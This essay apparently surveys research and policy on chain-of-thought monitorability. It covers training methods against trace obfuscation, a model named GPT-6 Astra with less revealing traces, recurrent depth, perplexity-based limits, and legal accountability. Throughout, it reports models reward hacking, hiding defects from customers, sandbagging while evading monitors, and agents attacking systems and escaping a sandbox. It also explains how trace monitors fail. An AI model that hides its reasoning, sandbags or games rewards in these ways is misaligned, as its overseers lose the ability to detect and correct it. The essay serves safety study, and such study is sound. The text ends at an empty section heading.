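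The other two repairs are more impressive. In one, the researchers returned to the coding task from their replication of OpenAI's experiment, trained three 7-billion-parameter models on it against a CoT monitor, and chose the one that hacked most. It hacked in 86% of its answers to new problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those hacks. The repair used no reward for passing tests. Averaged over five runs, it cut hacking to 27% and raised the share of problems the model really solved from 11% to 49%. The monitor caught 37% of the remaining hacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of other answers. Undetected hacks therefore fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%.

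Without the penalty on changed answers, the monitor had higher recall, at 55%, but wrongly flagged 20% of the answers that were not hacks. The model also solved only 21% of the problems, partly because ordinary wrong answers had replaced many of its hacks.

The improvement in honest solutions came mainly from the new traces. When the researchers gave the repaired model's traces to the original hacking model and let it write the code, it solved 48% of the problems, compared with 12% after its own traces. The traces had therefore kept their ordinary meaning, at least for solving the problem. Anwar and colleagues call this route "replacement", because the model now reasons and behaves differently. They distinguish it from "revelation", in which the model behaves as before but its trace discloses more.

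In the last repair, GPT-OSS-120B acted as a customer-support agent for an invented company. The researchers had fine-tuned it on synthetic documents that led it to deny known product defects, and then on documents about a monitor that would look for such concealment. Before the repair, it denied defects in 56% of the cases where its internal data confirmed one, and a CoT monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the repair, it denied defects in 25% of such cases, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of these cases to about 2%. The denial rate varied widely between runs, but the monitor consistently caught a larger share of denials after the repair.

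### Models with undamaged traces

The researchers also applied the objective to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that nobody had deliberately degraded, using three benchmarks of harmful requests. Two CoT monitors and a probe tried to predict from part of a trace whether the model's response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. The better of the two monitors still reached only 70% to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Unsafe responses became less common on two benchmarks and slightly more common on the third.

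To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, the researchers sampled new answers from successive points in a trace and looked for passages that changed the likely answer. On ethical judgements where the prompt contained a hint favouring one option, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's traces with such a passage rose from 24% to 32% after training. But the traces more than doubled in length, and these passages made up a smaller proportion of them. With 100 cases, the increase could also be due to chance. The researchers chose the model from step 50 after seeing that traces kept getting wordier with further training.

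Anwar and colleagues tested models with deliberately induced faults, and they acknowledge that the gains may not extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents. They also don't know whether the gains would last through later training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor.

### Teaching a model to admit the exploit

Mutual information rewards any trace that predicts the answer. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead taught a model to admit when a cue had determined its answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model, multiple-choice questions with cues pointing to a wrong option, such as the remark about a Stanford professor. When the model followed a cue without mentioning it, Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning to say that the cue had determined the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned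 the model on the edited text.

Next came RL with a flawed reward that paid for the wrong answer whenever a cue was present. This reward depended only on the answer. The researchers had used two kinds of cue for fine-tuning and measured the results on five others:

| Preparation before RL | Undetected hacks before RL | Undetected hacks after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 2.5% | 99% |
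| Training to admit their influence | 6% | 6% |

All three models learned to follow the cues almost every time, so training a model to admit hacks did not make it behave better. The model trained to ignore cues had the best result before RL but the worst afterwards, because RL restored the hacking and the model almost never mentioned it. The model trained to admit hacks did so in 43% of cases before RL and 94% afterwards, although RL did not reward admissions.

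The admissions also became less useful during RL. By the end, the model said a cue had influenced it almost every time, even when the cue had not changed its answer. Such frequent admissions catch nearly every hack, but developers can't use them to tell which answers to distrust. This mattered little here because nearly every cued answer was a hack by then, but it would matter where hacks are rare. The wording also became vaguer, and the model often mentioned a hint without saying what it would otherwise have answered.

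Turpin and colleagues also warn that, on tasks too difficult to hack without written reasoning, a model taught to discuss hacks in its trace may discover some it would otherwise have missed. They advise developers not to train against the monitor that reads the model's admissions of hacking.

### Confessions outside the trace

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward admissions without rewarding the trace. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed each one. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score affects only the confession, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

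In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect confessing honestly to be easier than confessing falsely. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so that hacking earns more reward. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time, but a model that confesses honestly can point to the exact lines of code where it hacked. As long as the judge accepts this evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more than a false one.

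OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure seems to count all responses, including good ones, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. In another experiment, a weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions on a task with strict word counts. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts beside its sentences. Its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all these failures.

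Barak and colleagues regard confessions as a complement to traces. When they tried confessions on Guan and colleagues' tests, a monitor often did worse with a confession than with a trace, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of those tests concern the influence of hints, which is not quite what a confession reports. A model may also answer honestly about the rules it was given but leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. But confessions worked even when the model had written no trace, so they might remain useful if traces become unreadable.

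The methods touch different text:

| Method | What the developer rewards or has the model imitate | Text that this trains directly | Under Mowshowitz's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | A trace that predicts the answer | The trace, with a separate limit on changes to the answer | Forbidden |
| Training to admit hacks | Edited reasoning, then answers during RL | The trace and answer during imitation | Imitation stage forbidden |
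| Confessions | An honest report after the answer | The confession | Allowed |

Confession training could still change traces through parametric spillover, but it does not reward a trace for what it contains.

### Is a rewarded trace still evidence?

A defender of the strict rule can object that a trace can be informative to read without being good evidence of how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI argues that traces are revealing partly because RL selects the reasoning that is most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. A reward for informativeness also selects reasoning for its effect on a reader's predictions, so some of the reasoning may be there because it earns that reward, even if it did not help the model reach its answer.

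The mathematics leaves room for this. Let A be the property a monitor looks for, such as whether code is a hack. In the paper that introduced the objective, Anwar and colleagues show that

I(Y; Z | X) = I(A; Z | X) + I(Y; Z | A, X)

The first term on the right is how much the trace reveals about the property, and the second is how much it reveals about other details of the answer. Training raises the total, but the entire increase could be in the second term. A reader could then predict every variable name in a program from the trace and still be no better able to tell whether the program cheats.

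The analysis also assumes that the property is a feature of the output, so it does not cover a model's goals or whether the model suspects a test. In the customer-support task, the trace "there is no public advisory, so answer no" may predict the answer as well as a trace in which the model admits to misleading the customer. The objective therefore offers little protection for the remarks that Redwood fears losing, in which a model mentions a bad goal before acting on it.

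In the same paper, the researchers tested whether models would game the reward. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on science questions and, in one condition, told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The mutual-information estimate was about a quarter higher than without the hint, while coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. The researchers do not consider the difference in mutual information meaningful, and a judge found explicit attempts at gaming in only about 1% of traces. But the model's habits changed considerably after one hint, and a frontier model may work out how its developer rewards it without being told.

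Critics can also point out that researchers judge success partly by measures closely related to the reward. A trace that leads clearly to the answer will tend to score well for coverage. But in the earlier replications of OpenAI's experiment, pressure from a monitor raised coverage in two environments while making the traces less truthful, so higher coverage doesn't show that traces are more truthful. The results on hacks and product denials are much better evidence, because hidden tests and internal defect records showed what the model had done, and neither was used to calculate the reward.

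The case against the strict rule starts from the fact that traces can degrade even when no reward depends on them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that ordinary RL with checkable answers can instead increase monitorability as a side effect. But training on very hard tasks brought negligible gains, and allowing longer contexts could reduce them. A developer who relies on this effect still has to accept whatever the task reward does to the trace.

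Rewarding mutual information also avoids the main flaw of the penalty in OpenAI's experiment, because a model gets no extra reward for an innocent-looking trace unless that trace also makes its answer more predictable. When Anwar and colleagues added this reward to training against a monitor, the models stopped hacking in the coding task and never began in the mathematics task. In the formalisation task, they hacked less but did not stop. This is good evidence that pressure on a trace need not produce obfuscation, which weakens the case for a strict rule against ever applying such pressure.

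The evidence is weaker that a developer should apply the method to a frontier model with readable traces. If the traces are already informative, the possible gain is small and the developer risks damaging the best evidence it has. The case for the method is stronger when a model's traces are no longer informative, though the developer would need to keep an untouched copy of the model to find out what had gone wrong.

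### A test that would decide the matter

In a convincing test, one group of researchers would plant a hidden motive and several kinds of misbehaviour in a model without telling a second group. The second group would train one copy of the model on the mutual-information objective, another to write longer traces, and a third on neither. The first group would then compare the three copies using measures kept out of training, including monitors from other model families.

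The comparison should cover cases where all three copies misbehave, with each monitor set to the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, less hacking or a monitor that flags more often could be mistaken for better reasoning traces. The first group should also swap traces between copies, as Anwar and colleagues did, to check that the reasoning still affects what the model does. All three copies should then go through further RL on ordinary tasks, including some where concealment is rewarded and the prompt includes an explanation of how the reward works.

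A ban on all direct pressure would be too broad if monitors still found more of the planted misbehaviour in the first copy than in the copy with longer traces, and the hidden motive appeared at least as often in the first copy's traces. The strict rule would be justified for this method too if mutual information and coverage rose but detection did not, or if the motive disappeared from the traces.

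## GPT-6 Astra and losses of monitorability with other causes

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning traces reveal less to a monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on the traces. If so, the traces became less useful for monitoring even though OpenAI kept them out of the reward. Astra is therefore a good test of how well the rule against training on traces protects monitorability.

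### What a monitor could still detect

OpenAI ran an expanded version of Guan and colleagues' evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. It gave the monitor the trace alone, the actions and answers alone, or all three. At most trace lengths, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol with the trace alone, and significantly lower with all three. It scored higher on Astra only with the actions and answers alone.

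Most of the loss of monitorability comes from shorter traces. Astra writes less than Sol, sometimes nothing or almost nothing, and often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. In three of the test environments, the monitorability gap between the two models largely closes among longer traces of equal length. It remains in two others, where OpenAI's change to the prompt shifts Astra's answers but the reasons in its trace seem unrelated to the change.

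Comparing traces of equal length isolates the cause but understates the practical loss, because a monitor has to work with whatever the model writes. When both models are set to medium reasoning, Astra's traces are much shorter than Sol's, and Astra scores lower in almost every environment.

Astra's better result with actions alone is only partly encouraging. On some questions, Astra's final answers were more likely than Sol's to acknowledge the hint that had influenced them. But in one sabotage test, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the violation less skilfully than Sol did. In two other environments, OpenAI attributes the difference mostly to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

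OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour partly by reading the traces, so a model with less revealing traces may receive fewer flags for that reason alone. In another test, which avoids this problem, OpenAI planted a forbidden target beside very difficult hacking tasks and checked whether the models attacked it. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did.

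### Controllability before and after Astra

Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a much more reassuring result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The study introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lower case, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. A model's controllability score is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

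The researchers tested 13 reasoning models, and OpenAI reported that current frontier models followed instructions about their reasoning 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum from the accompanying paper, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI probably left that model out of its range because it was no longer current. Its high score is interesting because Anthropic's training had probably put pressure on its traces. The models followed comparable instructions about their final output far more often, 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

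Other results also seemed encouraging. Telling models that they were being monitored raised controllability by at most four percentage points. Models controlled their traces less well when they reasoned for longer, and RL cut the controllability score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, to less than a tenth of its original value. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point, but said it did not know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low.

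Astra's results have made that finding outdated. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Compliance rose on all three of OpenAI's question sets and for all eight types of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release, found compliance of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol in its own evaluation.

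OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else, a test similar to Long's experiments with Claude. Astra described a sunlit desk in its trace, then answered correctly, while GPT-5.5 and Sol kept returning to the question in their traces. Astra's result shows that the content of a trace can be unrelated to the answer that follows. It does not establish that Astra reasoned in secret, because a trivia question may require only recall.

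Following an instruction about lower-case letters is also very different from concealing a plan, so OpenAI tested concealment more directly by telling both models to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in the traces caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The models were following instructions, so these figures measure their ability to sandbag and hide it, not their inclination to do so.

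Astra apparently still can't hide reasoning it needs to write down. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems to solve during ordinary programming work, each of which took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw both traces and actions always noticed. A sensitive monitor with the same access also caught nearly every case of sabotage in a test on a copy of OpenAI's own systems. The argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing therefore still holds for Astra, but it applies to fewer tasks than before.

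### Recurrent depth

AISI tested how well the models could do mathematics without writing a trace. It estimated that, in a single pass, Sol has a 50% chance of solving competition problems that take humans 3.6 minutes, while Astra has the same chance on problems that take 30.9 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

A change in Astra's architecture may be part of the explanation. An ordinary transformer uses each layer once per token. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers more than once before it writes each token. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this design is commercially attractive because a model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing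 less memory.

If a model has L layers and uses each of them r times per token, it can do at most r × L successive steps before it writes. A calculation that needs D successive steps therefore requires at least

D / (r × L)

tokens. The table applies this to an invented calculation of 12,000 steps in a model with 100 layers.

| Times the model uses each layer per token | Successive steps per token | Minimum number of tokens |
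|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 |
| 2 | 200 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 120 | 12,000 | 1 |

With two passes, the model still has to write a good deal, though a monitor gets half as many intermediate results. With 120 passes, the model could do the whole calculation before writing its first token. Researchers use the term "neuralese" for reasoning that happens inside the network in a form people can't read.

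The Information, a technology news site, reported two days before Astra's release that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. Greenblatt responded that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Kokotajlo was equally alarmed. Some critics objected more to the precedent than to the size of the step, because they think no company should give up any monitorability for performance.

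Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little reasoning before writing a token. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but argued that OpenAI had used it sparingly enough that the model still depended on its reasoning trace.

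The mathematics test supports him on that point, since Astra could not do long calculations unnoticed. But he makes the comparison with GPT-4, and the change from Sol to Astra is what matters for monitoring. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice its depth, Astra would be four times as deep as Sol, even though both were within a factor of two of GPT-4. Depth is also a poor guide to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. AISI's estimate for mathematics, measured in minutes of human work, rose nearly ninefold. That is more than even a fourfold increase in depth would suggest, although the estimate need not rise in proportion to the number of layers.

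In another independent comparison that Understanding AI cites, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable succeeded on 20% of such tasks (odds of 1 to 4), Astra would succeed on about 68%.

The critics' longer-term worry is that if a little looping makes a model better and cheaper, developers have a reason to try more of it. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed shared this worry, and Pachocki's figure cannot settle it either.

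### What OpenAI found about the causes

OpenAI is "quite confident" that Astra's new architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. The timing is consistent with this, since controllability had already risen more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol, and Understanding AI reports that OpenAI introduced recurrent depth with Astra. However, OpenAI's statement does not address whether the new architecture helped Astra reason without a trace.

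OpenAI also found that controllability was correlated with the ability to work without a trace. A plausible reason is that rewriting the trace to satisfy an odd instruction risks a wrong answer if the model needs the trace to reach the answer, but not if it already has the answer.

In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI published a wider study of causes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined pretraining, architecture, RL and data generated by other models. Pachocki was one of the senior authors. They used two proxies for monitorability, the ability to solve problems without a trace and controllability, and found that different stages of development affected different proxies:

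| Stage | Effect | Does Mowshowitz's rule restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a trace | No |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a trace | No |
| RL | Can increase controllability | Only if the reward depends on the trace or a monitor's verdict |
| Model-generated data | Can increase controllability | Only if the new model learns to imitate traces |

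Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Developers lower perplexity with larger models, more computation and better data, and they do so because it makes a model better at almost everything. The effect on traces is therefore a by-product of ordinary progress. A developer could avoid looping its layers, but it could hardly avoid building better base models without giving up on improving its products.

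Astra became better at controlling its trace during RL, contrary to the trend in the March study, where RL made the small open model much worse at it. OpenAI notes that earlier models had not shown this improvement. The result is evidence against relying on longer RL to make traces less like answers and so weaken spillover from rewards for answers. Spillover may be part of the cause, for example if rewards for following instructions in answers also taught Astra to follow them in its trace, but OpenAI was still investigating the change when it released the model.

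Model-generated data could also pass on habits that earlier models acquired under direct pressure. The strict wording would block part of this route by forbidding imitation of traces, but it would still allow imitation of answers and pretraining on model-written text.

### How far the proxies can be trusted

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but take them together as evidence that models become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. A model that can work without a trace may still write one, and a model that can change its trace may never use that ability to mislead anyone. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that more controllable models were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests.

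Astra's results partly support this. Its monitorability mostly recovered when it wrote longer traces, although its controllability was almost four times Sol's on traces of the same length. Yet in the sandbagging test, the two models differed greatly in how well they could conceal what they were doing. Controllability is probably most informative about tasks a model can do without much reasoning, because the model is then free to write something else.

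Longer traces also offer a partial remedy. Inc. Russia notes OpenAI's earlier finding that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model with the long trace costs more to run, and a company that handles millions of requests would pay the extra cost on each one. Much of the pressure on monitorability is therefore commercial, and keeping graders away from traces does not reduce it.

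Later evidence is consistent with the November study. Based on AISI's testing, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading trace monitors in some tests.

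Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in an AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full traces. A plausible excuse in a trace could make a monitor perform worse than it would without the trace. But OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or an explanation, and AISI raised the possibility that models from the same family share blind spots. The result is a reason to test monitors with and without traces, but it is not enough evidence to conclude that traces generally mislead them.

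The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that monitoring will probably never again be as easy as it is now, and that within a year it will very likely be inadequate for what developers now use it for. The direction of that forecast fits the evidence, but the one-year timeline is much less certain because OpenAI has not yet established why Astra's controllability rose or whether it can reverse the rise in later models.

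### Whether Astra counts against the rule

If OpenAI did not train Astra on a monitor's findings, Astra is not evidence against Mowshowitz's central claim about that kind of training. It does show that following the rule against such training is not enough to keep traces monitorable, because better pretraining, a deeper network and ordinary RL can all make traces less useful even when every grader is given only the answers.

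Some doubt remains about whether OpenAI avoided training on Astra's reasoning traces. Anthropic had to withdraw a similar assurance about Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's assurance is more credible because it has an automated detector for graded traces, but it claims only that there was "no significant" pressure, which is weaker than claiming there was none. Astra may also have inherited something from earlier models.

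High controllability gives developers a further reason not to penalise traces. In the earlier calculation about OpenAI's penalty experiment, training favoured honest work until more than 30% of hacks escaped the monitor. If a model could already keep its plans out of its trace, 40% of its hacks might escape from the start. Hacking would then earn more reward than honest work from the first training step, and the early improvement that OpenAI saw in 2025 might never appear. Nobody has run this experiment on a model like Astra, and a high controllability score does not translate directly into an escape rate. Still, penalising traces seems riskier for such a model.

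Astra weakens the case for the strictest wording of the ban. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without creating an incentive to obfuscate. Some of these, like the reward for mutual information, would have to reward the content of traces, which Mowshowitz forbids. Developers gave up little by ruling out such methods when traces were informative by default, but if traces are becoming less informative anyway, a ban on every reward for traces may block one of the few ways to make them informative again.

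Korbak and colleagues make a milder request, that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. This fits the case better because it covers architecture and data as well as the reward. OpenAI could still have used recurrent depth, but it would have had to treat the change as a safety decision, measure the loss of monitorability, and weigh that loss against the gain in performance.

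## From research norm to company policy and proposed limits

Mowshowitz's rule and the milder request by Korbak and colleagues were not binding when they appeared in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted versions of the rule. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers stop at a shared limit until they have better ways to monitor their models.

### What the companies say they do

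In March 2025 OpenAI advised developers only against strong pressure on reasoning traces. It went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for RL runs. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI thinks developers should have similar documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, though it treats a full safety case as an aspiration.

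OpenAI's guidelines say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is similar to Mowshowitz's rule for traces but narrower. A developer could follow it and still train a model to imitate selected traces, as in deliberative alignment, because imitation involves no grader. OpenAI also recommends tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. If a team finds an exploit in a trace and teaches the grader to recognise it from the model's actions, the trace has influenced training without being an input to the reward. Mowshowitz would allow this sparingly.

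Another guideline concerns the habits that models inherit from their predecessors. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to track every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that they can undo its effects. Hiding reasoning traces from graders would not prevent models from inheriting these habits.

Anthropic's stated policy is to avoid training on reasoning traces. It has acknowledged one exception, in which filters with access to the traces helped select transcripts for Mythos Preview to imitate. Both companies have also accidentally broken their own practice, so a stated policy is limited evidence of what graders receive.

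Google DeepMind's part in the debate is easier to see in its researchers' papers. Some DeepMind researchers signed Korbak and colleagues' paper, and Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a test for which rewards on traces are likely to do harm. Neither paper sets company policy on graders, and a researcher's signature does not bind an employer. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google founded with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, has offered only qualified advice on traces.

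### Who checks

Inside OpenAI, several senior people should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. IT之家 lists the reviewers as the head of the research group or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

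All of these reviewers work for OpenAI or govern it. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
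- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claim about incentives is about how OpenAI trained its models, and the claim about detection is about how monitorable they turned out to be, so a developer could be right about one and wrong about the other. OpenAI will give Apollo training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training. An outsider would need this kind of access to find a grader that reads traces.

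Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These terms are better than a summary that OpenAI edits alone, though readers may still have to take some findings on trust.

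Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the agreements give them less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. Goodfire, one of the four assessors, will use its tools to monitor training runs. It is also part of the wider dispute because its hallucination experiment trained a model on probe scores, which Mowshowitz's rule forbids.

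### The researchers' letter

On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published a letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitorability. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job, and Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In a statement quoted by CBS News, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

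The letter's three recommendations, which Mowshowitz reproduces, are that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the monitorability of frontier models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. An OpenAI research leader wrote in a memo to staff that the company "strongly agreed". Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

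The recommendation on monitorability would apply not just to graders but also to recurrent depth, pretraining and anything else that makes traces less useful. But OpenAI had released Astra a month earlier knowing that its traces revealed less than Sol's, so OpenAI's agreement to the recommendation means little until it specifies how large a loss of monitorability it would refuse to accept. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, since employees who are unsure what they may disclose are likely to tell outside assessors less.

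### Shared limits based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki's proposal of 22 November goes beyond training methods. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers agree not to exceed a common capability limit until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to CoT monitors.

He would base the limit partly on log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity defined in the previous section. A lower value again means better prediction. Pachocki published values for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The third column below gives the corresponding perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

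| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive reasoning in writing |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

If L is a model's log-perplexity, the first limit would take the form

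L ≥ L₁ until developers reach milestone M₁

with further limits and milestones after that. Pachocki gives no value for L₁. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, that he also leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it.

Pachocki considers the problem urgent because AI may soon speed up research on pretraining. He thinks 2027 could bring a rush of advances like the recent one in mathematics, and he doubts that progress on alignment and monitoring would keep pace. He also expects current methods of auditing models to degrade further as log-perplexity falls towards 0.7. Mowshowitz's rule is meant to preserve CoT monitoring, but Pachocki expects developers to need a replacement for it.

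OpenAI developed the idea in a 30 November post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability. The post pairs perplexity with other evaluations, as Pachocki did.

### Problems with the measure

Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning does not lower it, although such reasoning greatly improves performance. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same despite being nearly three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's value would therefore have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress on reasoning models up to late 2025. It would also miss the rise in Astra's controllability during RL. The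 limit fits better with OpenAI's finding that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a written trace.

Companies' figures are also hard to compare, because models divide text into tokens differently. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests using bits per byte:

bits per byte = L / (b · ln 2)

where b is the average number of bytes in a token. A log-perplexity of 0.8 with four-byte tokens and one of 1.0 with five-byte tokens both come to 0.29 bits per byte. If the limit applied to the value per token, a company could appear to have a weaker model simply by using longer tokens. Microsoft avoided this problem when it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and test data, with OpenAI's permission.

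A limit also gives a company near it a reason to make its model score worse, the reverse of the usual incentive to cheat. The company could choose text that its model predicts poorly, or make the model's probabilities less accurate without removing much of its ability. An outside body would therefore have to choose the data and run the test. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI can currently verify the published values, because they come from the company's private code.

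### Accountability after an incident

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a legal case for monitorability in *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare. They argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that greater capability must not come at the expense of scrutability. They begin with incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

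After an incident like these, server logs may show what an agent did but not why. An informative reasoning trace can help show whether the agent mistook a real server for a simulated one or knew it was real. The trace may also show whether the developer ignored warnings, which matters wherever responsibility depends on what the developer knew or should have foreseen. Without such traces, a developer that made its model harder to monitor might more easily deny fault.

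A legislature could avoid part of this problem by making developers liable for harm whether or not they were at fault. Victims would then need less evidence about the model's reasoning, though investigators would still need that evidence to prevent similar harm. Traces can also be misleading, especially if the model can control them as well as Astra can. They are useful only if the developer has kept them intact, which is why OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can later alter them.

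### Banning a method or requiring a result

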